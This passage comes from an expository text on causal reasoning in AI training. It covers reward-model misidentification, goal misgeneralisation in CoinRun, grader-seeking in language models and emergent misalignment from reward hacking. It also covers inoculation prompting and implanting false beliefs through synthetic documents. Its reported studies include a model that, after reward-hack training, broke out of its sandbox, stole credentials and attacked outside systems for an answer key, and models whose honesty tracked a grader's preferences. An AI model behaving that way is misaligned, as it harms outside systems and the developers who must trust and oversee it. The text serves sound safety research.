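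Some behaviour fits the hypothesis. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), language models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their minds 17.2 per cent of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2 per cent when they couldn't, although seeing it gave them no new information about the question. The researchers recognised that simple copying could account for part of the difference. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that models often repeat the most frequent action in their context even when it brings little reward. This resembles the repetition in the slot machine example, but copying would produce the same pattern. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 avoided this habit but still settled too early on the best action it had tried. The paper attributes the repetition to pretraining and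 proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models carrying out long series of simple steps make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones. This is closer to the card game than to the two boxes, since past mistakes are evidence that whoever is writing makes mistakes. Telling the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but hiding older steps helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect occurs regardless of model size and disappears in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. Users can turn this mode on or off in the Qwen3 models involved, so reasoning during the task seems to matter, not only earlier training.

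A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them apart from others' words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B answers written by itself and by four other models. After post-training, the model was much more certain of the next word when reading its own answers. The version with only pretraining showed almost no difference. In OLMo 3, the effect appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training did not train the model on text it was generating at the time, so this kind of recognition does not require reinforcement learning.

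A model can recognise its own words and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. Once it has settled on a topic, it can reasonably be more certain of what it will write next, but it should not become more certain of the facts. G. and Lindsey's measure does not distinguish between these two kinds of certainty. They also did not test agents whose own text alternates with tool results and documents, and the models they used were much less capable than the best ones.

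By 2026, researchers were training language models with *on-policy self-distillation*, a method closely related to counterfactual teaching. The model attempts a problem as the student, while a copy of the model acts as the teacher. The teacher can see a reference solution, and it predicts each next word of the student's attempt. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under a standard training objective, the best student matches the teacher's predictions averaged over everything the student cannot see. In the two-box example, that average would correctly give each box a probability of one half.

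But the student can have the right beliefs and still learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agent could pay a small fee to look inside a box before choosing. An expert who knows θ never pays, so an agent that copies him never learns to look, and finds the prize half the time. This may explain a finding by Kaur and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), that teachers with extra information can suppress a model's habits of checking and correcting itself. In *DOPD* (2026), giving extra information only to the teacher or only to the student brought small early gains but worse performance later in training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student could work it out from what it sees, and harmful if the student would have to assume it. Reinforcement learning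 that rewarded the agent for finding the prize, rather than for copying the expert, would give it a reason to pay to look.

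## Learned rewards and goals that track the wrong feature

An agent rewarded for its results, instead of for copying an expert, can go wrong in two other ways. The reward may credit a feature that merely correlates with good results. Even if the reward is correct, the agent may learn to pursue something that happened to coincide with high reward in training.

### Whose model is mistaken

Developers usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model on human judgements and use its score to train a chatbot. Suppose the raters prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to be longer. The reward model can then predict the ratings fairly well from length alone:

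intended reward: answer → accuracy → reward

learned reward: answer → length → reward

A chatbot trained on the learned reward will pad its answers. Its implicit causal model is correct, because longer answers get higher rewards. The mistake is in the reward model, which scores answers as if length caused the raters' approval. Because the chatbot's answers affect its reward through their length, it has an instrumental control incentive on length, but it has none on accuracy if the score ignores accuracy.

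In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right and the agent's goal is wrong. Suppose a game rewards an agent for touching a coin, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level:

true structure: moves → touching the coin → reward

agent's implicit model: moves → reaching the right-hand end → reward

The two diagrams predict the same rewards in training. An agent with this implicit model has a control incentive on its position and none on the coin. Correcting the reward model would stop the chatbot's padding, but this game's reward is already correct.

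Human raters can also cause the problem. Ward and colleagues point out that a rater may approve of a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. If raters like long or flattering answers for their own sake, a reward model that gives credit for length or flattery correctly predicts their approval, and the mistake is treating approval as quality. The chatbot also has a control incentive on the rater's preferences, even in a single exchange, because the rater must read the answer before judging it. Giving the rater an AI adviser may expose some bad answers, but it does not remove this path, and it adds an incentive to deceive the adviser.

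### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. If r is the score, the model's probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how this goes wrong in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They knew the true reward in each task, so they could generate 52,326 error-free comparisons and check the results. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

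| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful agent did, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, it scored 45.0 and the successful agent scored 3.4, although their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

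The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. In the comparisons, faster movement correlated with slightly higher reward, so the learned reward gave a little credit for speed. At the usual speeds this did no harm, and the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. Reinforcement learning then produced faster movement than any in the comparisons, and the credit for speed outweighed everything else.

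The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, a simplified version of the true reward is −|x|. A learned reward of −x agrees with it everywhere in front of the face. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20.

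In this second failure, the spoon's position does affect the reward, so the correlation isn't spurious in the usual sense. The learned causal graph has the right arrow, and the only error is in the effect's size and direction when the spoon is behind the head. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot, almost in proportion to the number removed, but did not seem to help the feeding robot.

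They also varied other features of the training:

- Larger reward models did not reliably produce better behaviour.
- Noisy preferences made behaviour much worse while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. One kind of noise flipped 10 per cent of the answers, and another left out pairs in which both attempts were poor. Some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.
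- When the reward model could not see the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. An agent with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time.
- In the scratching task, more data, larger models and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

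As with the cloned drivers that copied their own past, a test on held-back records can favour the worse system. The noisy rewards were closer to the true reward than the noise-free ones in the situations that the comparisons covered, but further from it in the situations that the trained agents reached. Tien and colleagues tried penalising agents for straying from familiar situations, but the agents exploited the penalty too and did even worse. They suggest collecting new comparisons during training, which would cover the situations an agent reaches. These were small networks controlling simulated robots, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots, but the gap between accuracy and behaviour could arise wherever an agent can reach situations outside the comparisons. The 2024 paper *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* calls the problem *reward confusion*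 and treats it as one way agents come to pursue the wrong goal.

### Teaching a reward model what matters

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of spurious features and those that strengthen the influence of real causes. It lists length, flattery, associations with particular concepts and demographic bias among known faults.

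A designer who knows which feature is misleading can train against it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites one such method, by Wang and colleagues, which penalises dependence on spurious features named in advance. The paper's own method, Crome, is for cases where nobody has a list of misleading features. Crome uses a language model to identify the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one of those qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

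Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. If two answers about photosynthesis follow a question about tax, both are useless, however long or well formatted they are, and the reward model learns to score them as a tie. For these pairs, training minimises

−½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The expression is smallest when the scores are equal. A reward model could satisfy it by first checking relevance, and still favour length among relevant answers, so whether the lesson carries over is a matter for experiment.

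The following results are for a 9-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

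Srivastava and colleagues tested two kinds of reward model with each of three base models. Crome averaged higher than RRM in all six combinations, but scored lower on ordinary chat in five and on difficult chat in three. The gains came mostly from safety and reasoning.

The researchers also changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in one set-up. But most of the fragility remained, as Crome's accuracy was 19.8 per cent lower on altered inputs than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5 per cent for RRM.

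In the theory behind Crome, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a real quality of an answer, such as clarity, never changes a spurious one, such as length. But clearer or more complete answers are often longer. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that such effects occur, and use the unrelated questions to try to address them.

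In a test of Crome's effect on a chatbot's output, reward models picked the best of several answers. When they chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred the Crome-trained model's pick 45 per cent of the time and the ordinarily trained model's pick 22 per cent of the time, with ties in the rest. This is a milder test than the million steps of reinforcement learning under which the robots' rewards failed, because reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that no ordinary sample contains.

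*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematical problems, the model's average score hardly varied with answer length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). Accuracy still fell when flattering phrases were present as a misleading cue, by 1.7 points on familiar problems and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones. The length result compares answers that happened to differ in length, so it concerns P(score | length), whereas the effect of padding an answer depends on P(score | do(length)). If the longer answers in the test were slightly worse, a bonus for length could offset their lower quality and keep the average score flat. Lengthening the same answer without improving it would be a more direct test.

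### The coin at the end of the level

Even a perfect reward model doesn't determine what goal the agent will learn to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. They trained agents on many generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places.

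The agents still avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. A competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage, because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident fairly often. In a later check, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

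A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. The incentive to do so was tiny. If running right catches a randomly placed coin about 55 per cent of the time, ignoring the coin costs at most

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

or just under 1 per cent of the available reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found another remedy that needed little variety. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

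In another game, agents trained in a maze with cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

They also trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward was correct in every training level, but because the target was always a yellow line, training did not determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

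In a third game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, agents went out of their way to gather all of them before opening the last chests. The agents had learned to pursue a real cause of reward, unlike the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, but they kept collecting keys after they had enough for every chest.

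"Go right" also describes only part of what the CoinRun agents learned. Langosco and colleagues trained them with an actor-critic method and found that the critic gave its highest scores to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic gave lower scores to the positions beyond it. One diagram can describe the actor's behaviour and another the critic's scores, but neither describes the whole system.

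### Language models that pursue the grader's approval

The CoinRun agents were small game-playing networks. In language models, researchers have since studied a different correlate of the intended goal, the approval of whatever grades the work. If a grader approves exactly the answers that developers want, a model with the goal of satisfying the developers will behave the same in training as one with the goal of satisfying the grader.

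Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and an opposing authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another. A second copy got the opposite documents. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style:

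gap = rate when the grader favours it − rate when the other authority favours it

For instance, if the copies use the style 80 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Teaching the model only about the grader would have been less informative, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues ran this test on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, its honesty depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences than it had early on.

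To validate the measure, they applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to *reward hack*, meaning to score well by exploiting flaws in the grading. That version's gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, the documents describe fictional graders, and the trend comes from a single training run of an older model.

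*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model never made such unauthorised attacks before this training. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward.

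This pattern fits a control incentive on the score: the model does harm when that leads to a better score. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself favoured cheating, because the grading in these environments was flawed. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model keeps pursuing a score in new situations, against the instructions it has there. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents. Their comparison supports this for the model they trained, but it can't establish what caused the behaviour of other companies' systems.

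"Pursuing reward" may also be too specific a description. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. The same ambiguity arose in CoinRun, where the end of the level and the wall were in the same place throughout training.

### When one bad habit brings others

A model can also learn more than the behaviour training rewarded. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code made it more hostile to people in unrelated conversations, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments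 where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in tests unrelated to coding.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They used about 70,000 invented documents and three kinds of cheat, one of which ends the program before any test can fail. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though the prompt also asked them not to cheat. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents alone.

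The wider misalignment was inconsistent. The average rate of misaligned answers ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent in the Olmo runs that used documents alone. Most of the increase came from one test, "frame colleague", where rates ranged from 15 to 65 per cent. The run with the highest average was also hard to interpret, because the same model had become slightly more misaligned after similar training without cheats. In two of the four models, the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Learning to cheat may therefore explain only part of the misalignment in those models.

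One explanation is that the model draws a conclusion about its own character. In an invented example, 1 in 100 assistants is malicious. Malicious assistants write insecure code 80 per cent of the time without being asked, and the others do so 2 per cent of the time. Given insecure code, the probability of malice is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29

If a user has asked for insecure code and all assistants comply 80 per cent of the time, the probability that the assistant is malicious stays at 0.01. The request explains the code, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

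On this view, wider misalignment comes from a spurious correlation. In ordinary text, a bad character causes both cheating and other harm, so the two occur together. But in reinforcement learning the reward causes the cheating, so the cheating need not imply anything about character. A model that infers malice from it is treating an intervention as an observation, much as the agent with the two boxes did. This causal reading is an interpretation, not the researchers' established account, and fine-tuning may adjust a network's weights without any such inference. The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* proposes a similar explanation, in which the model infers what role it is meant to play.

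A model that has taken on a malicious character should misbehave whether or not anyone is grading it, whereas a model that seeks reward should misbehave mainly where this improves its score. Qi and colleagues' model fits the reward-seeking explanation, but hostile answers to casual questions earn no obvious reward, so they fit the malicious-character explanation. Both explanations may be right, for different models or kinds of training.

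### Inoculation prompting

If a request can explain away bad behaviour, adding one to the training data might stop the behaviour from spreading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the same technique without changing the answers, and report that it reduced unwanted behaviour in four fine-tuning settings without much loss of the wanted skills.

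In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both traits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. Every example had both traits, so the answers alone gave no reason to learn one and not the other.

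They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, so the misalignment it causes is hard to explain as harmful behaviour spreading from one subject to another.

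Whether the instruction works depends on its meaning. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned only code did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

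Tan and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction "explains away" the apparent ill intent in the data. More generally, they propose that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. This second explanation doesn't depend on inferences about character, and it also applies to the Spanish case. Neither explanation accounts for all their results, such as the finding that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated with a different instruction.

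Inoculation is harder when the behaviour is complicated. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes fine-tuning on more realistic reward hacks, which look like honest attempts but contain hidden special cases for the tests. It reports that simple requests to reward hack made little difference to the resulting misalignment, and that only a long instruction, adapted from the one used to generate the data, removed it. The author guesses that the model needs enough detail to recognise which behaviour the instruction covers. A commenter objected that such a long instruction might reduce all learning, and the experiment did not rule this out.

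An instruction may also fail to produce the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that this often happened with instructions meant to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Asking the models to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. The paper cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly also inoculate against it better.

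Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation could prevent the wider misalignment, and that telling a model not to cheat made the misalignment worse if the model learned to cheat anyway. Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with the smaller Olmo model, which learned to cheat under all of them. On two of the tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. Golechha and colleagues note that this experiment penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, and that their later runs without the penalty tended to produce more misalignment.

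Because reward hacking is hard to eliminate, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes preparing a model so that flawed rewards strengthen a harmless form of reward-seeking instead of a desire for long-term power. Several goals can be consistent with the same rewards, and developers would be deliberately shaping which one the model learns.

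## Whether more capable agents correct a wrong causal model

A mistaken causal model tends to reduce an agent's reward once conditions change, so one might expect the most capable agents to make the fewest such mistakes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. If an agent does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct an approximately correct causal model of that environment from the agent's behaviour. This holds however developers built or trained the agent.

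### Coping with new conditions

*Regret* is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible policy π*:

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]

The changes in the theorem are *local interventions*, which alter one or more variables by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing a variable, shifting it or reversing it. The theorem also covers random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which intervention was made but cannot retrain afterwards. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to work out what to do from what she knows about the treatment, the diseases and their symptoms.

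The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single policy is best in all conditions.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and not by changing anything else that the utility depends on. Forecasting and diagnosis usually meet this condition, but most control tasks don't.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function and the list of variables, which includes all common causes.
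- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe.

An invented example shows how the proof works. A system forecasts whether a cellar it can't see will flood, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The cellar floods with probability 0.8 if the pump is broken and 0.3 if the pump works, but an investigator can infer these probabilities only from the system's forecasts.

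She describes a lottery to the system. With probability q, someone breaks the pump and leaves the cellar alone. Otherwise, someone breaks the pump but keeps the cellar dry. The chance of a flood is 0.8q, so an optimal system changes its forecast from "dry" to "flood" when q reaches 0.625. The investigator tries different values of q until she finds this point, then calculates

P(flood | do(pump = broken)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

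A similar lottery with a working pump gives 0.3. The two figures differ, so the pump must affect flooding. The full proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes, holding the other variables fixed to find what each one depends on. This procedure recovers every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the utility. It can fail only in rare coincidences, such as when one variable changes how widely another varies but not its average, and only the average matters.

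An agent with some regret may change its forecast too early or too late. In the cellar example, with a regret of 0.04, the change can come anywhere between q = 0.6 and q = 0.65, so the investigator's estimate could be anything from 0.77 to 0.83. Doubling the regret to 0.08 widens the range of estimates to 0.74 to 0.87. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small and, conversely, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

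A system can therefore fail to learn weak causal links. If repairing the pump reduced the chance of a flood only from 0.80 to 0.79, a system could have a regret of 0.04 without learning that the repair had any effect.

### Reaching new goals

The second assumption excludes the recommender, because the posts it shows change the opinions that lead users to click. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that change their environment, but it examines how well an agent pursues new goals in one environment, not how well it copes with new environments.

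The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

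Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of this probability with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on the point at which the agent switches from one goal to another. For example, a robot with a button that works 30 per cent of the time might have to choose between having it work at most r times in 100 presses and having it work more than r times. When r is small, the robot should aim for more than r. It should switch to the other goal when r reaches about 30, so the value of r at which it switches reveals how often the button works.

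For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as possible | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 801 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it performs at this level on long enough tasks. For agents close to optimal, the model's error falls faster than the table suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

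Rare events are an exception. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, an agent in the middle row of the first column could misestimate that probability by up to 0.0033, more than three times its true value, and so could treat the accident as impossible. A low failure rate on long tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands unlikely disasters.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for goals that depend only on the next state and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent can choose the best action without knowing how likely it is to work. Such an agent is not necessarily ignorant. The language model trained with MONA gets no reward from later steps, but it had already learned a great deal about the world in pretraining.

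In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the result also holds when agents can't see everything, a case the 2025 proof left open.

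An accurate model of this kind can still reverse cause and effect. Suppose a barometer and the weather change in the same time step, and none of the agent's actions affects the barometer's reading. The agent can predict both perfectly, and reach every goal that depends on them, even if it treats the barometer as the cause of the weather. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

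### Why learned errors can survive

Training can correct a spurious correlation if it makes an agent perform badly in the conditions it meets, but a few bad cases may not be enough. In the coloured-digits example, a classifier that follows colour is right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent of the time when the colours are reversed, while one that follows shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both. If 5 per cent of training images have reversed colours and nothing else distinguishes them, following colour is still 81 per cent accurate. Following shape is more accurate only when reversed images exceed about 13 per cent of the total. Below that share, training would still favour colour over shape, even with a larger network or more data of the same kind.

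The 2024 theorem avoids this problem by requiring low regret under each shift and letting the agent know which shift has occurred. An agent that knew the colours were reversed could follow them in reverse and be right 90 per cent of the time. Correcting its causal model would therefore mean learning how colour depends on the conditions, rather than ignoring colour. A classifier that always followed shape would be more robust than one that always followed colour, but would still have a regret of 15 percentage points here.

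Few real systems encounter anything close to the theorem's full range of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. For example, a diagnostic system can predict illness by recognising the scanner at the hospital with the sickest patients, and it loses no accuracy as long as every hospital keeps its own scanner. If developers retrain a system after every change, it can also perform well without ever having a model that would have predicted the effects of the change.

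An agent may also lack the data it needs to correct its causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to a new environment involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data fit two causal graphs that recommend different decisions after a shift, no learner, however capable, can reliably choose between them without further assumptions. Unlabelled examples from the new conditions can sometimes show which graph is correct. For example, if a feature is an effect of the label, changing how common the label is will also change how common the feature is.

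The theorem therefore implies that a system that performs robustly has causal knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that larger models or longer training will produce robust performance. Developers can't use the theorem to conclude from high scores in familiar conditions that a system's causal model is right.

Better knowledge of the world also does not correct a wrong goal, because both theorems take the goal as given. An agent that runs to the end of every CoinRun level could know where the coin is and how to reach it. It would have high regret under the game's reward but zero regret under the goal it learned.

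### Why designed errors can survive

When a designer deliberately leaves out an effect, whether the omission counts as incompetence depends on the measure of performance. A recommender that overlooks its effect on opinions chooses the neutral post, which gets 1.00 click, over the polarising one, which gets 1.25. Measured by total clicks, its regret is 0.25. But if the objective counts only the clicks that would occur with opinions unchanged, the neutral post is the best choice and the regret is zero.

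Leaving an effect out of the system's causal model therefore conflicts with competence only if the system must also perform well where that effect matters. This happens if a company judges the recommender by engagement over six months, or uses the same system to plan a health campaign, which works by changing people's minds. A general-purpose model will face many tasks like the health campaign. It would be hard to keep such a model from learning about its influence on people, but it could still give that influence no weight when choosing posts.

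Holtman's counterfactual planning similarly separates what an agent knows from how it chooses, since the agent learns an accurate model but plans with an edited one. Neither theorem rules this out. Richens and colleagues emphasise that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. They add that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model instead of the true one, their procedure recovers the agent's own model. For Holtman's agent, that would presumably be the edited model, even though the system also contains an accurate one.

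An omission built into a learning rule, such as Q-learning's failure to account for interruptions, can persist no matter how long the agent trains. It is less likely to persist if developers train several agents and keep the one that collects the most reward.

Greater capability could make it easier to design systems that ignore some of their own effects. Making a recommender disregard its effect on people's preferences can require a causal model of that effect, which Carey thought most systems lacked. In response to doubts of this kind, Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned such a model, and that developers could extract it from the agent's behaviour. This would help only if the agent coped with changes to people's preferences and developers could observe its decisions under those changes.

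### Teaching a language model something false

Developers can also deliberately give a language model a false belief. They might do this to test whether the model misbehaves when it thinks it is unobserved, or to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. The main technique is *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a language model writes many documents that take a false claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and developers train the target model on them. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about their grader.

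A model that repeats a false fact may not believe it in any deeper sense. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose three tests of depth:

- whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, such as a rough numerical estimate that depends on it several steps away
- whether the belief survives when the model examines it or someone challenges it
- whether the model represents the fact internally in the same way as things it really knows, which they check with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity

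Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents often produced beliefs that behaved like real knowledge. Prompting with the fact did not, nor did mechanistic editing, which directly alters a model's internal workings. When the documents' facts contradicted basic knowledge of the world, the resulting beliefs were easier to overturn, and the probes could distinguish them from real knowledge.

They tested which features of the documents make a model adopt a false belief. They started with poor documents, which were vague, contradicted the intended story and contained unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude revise one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents more consistent and more direct about the false fact helped considerably, but making them more realistic helped much less. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made little difference.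 What the models learned seems to have depended mainly on how clearly and consistently the documents supported the fact, whereas a careful reader would give more weight to a reliable source.

A false belief can also affect other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 and might then expect astronomy textbooks to change in 2026. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a related experiment in which models were trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views changed less on topics further from the training material, but the change still affected their performance on a separate task that tested for gender bias. This is only indirect evidence about implanted beliefs, because political opinions may spread differently from facts.

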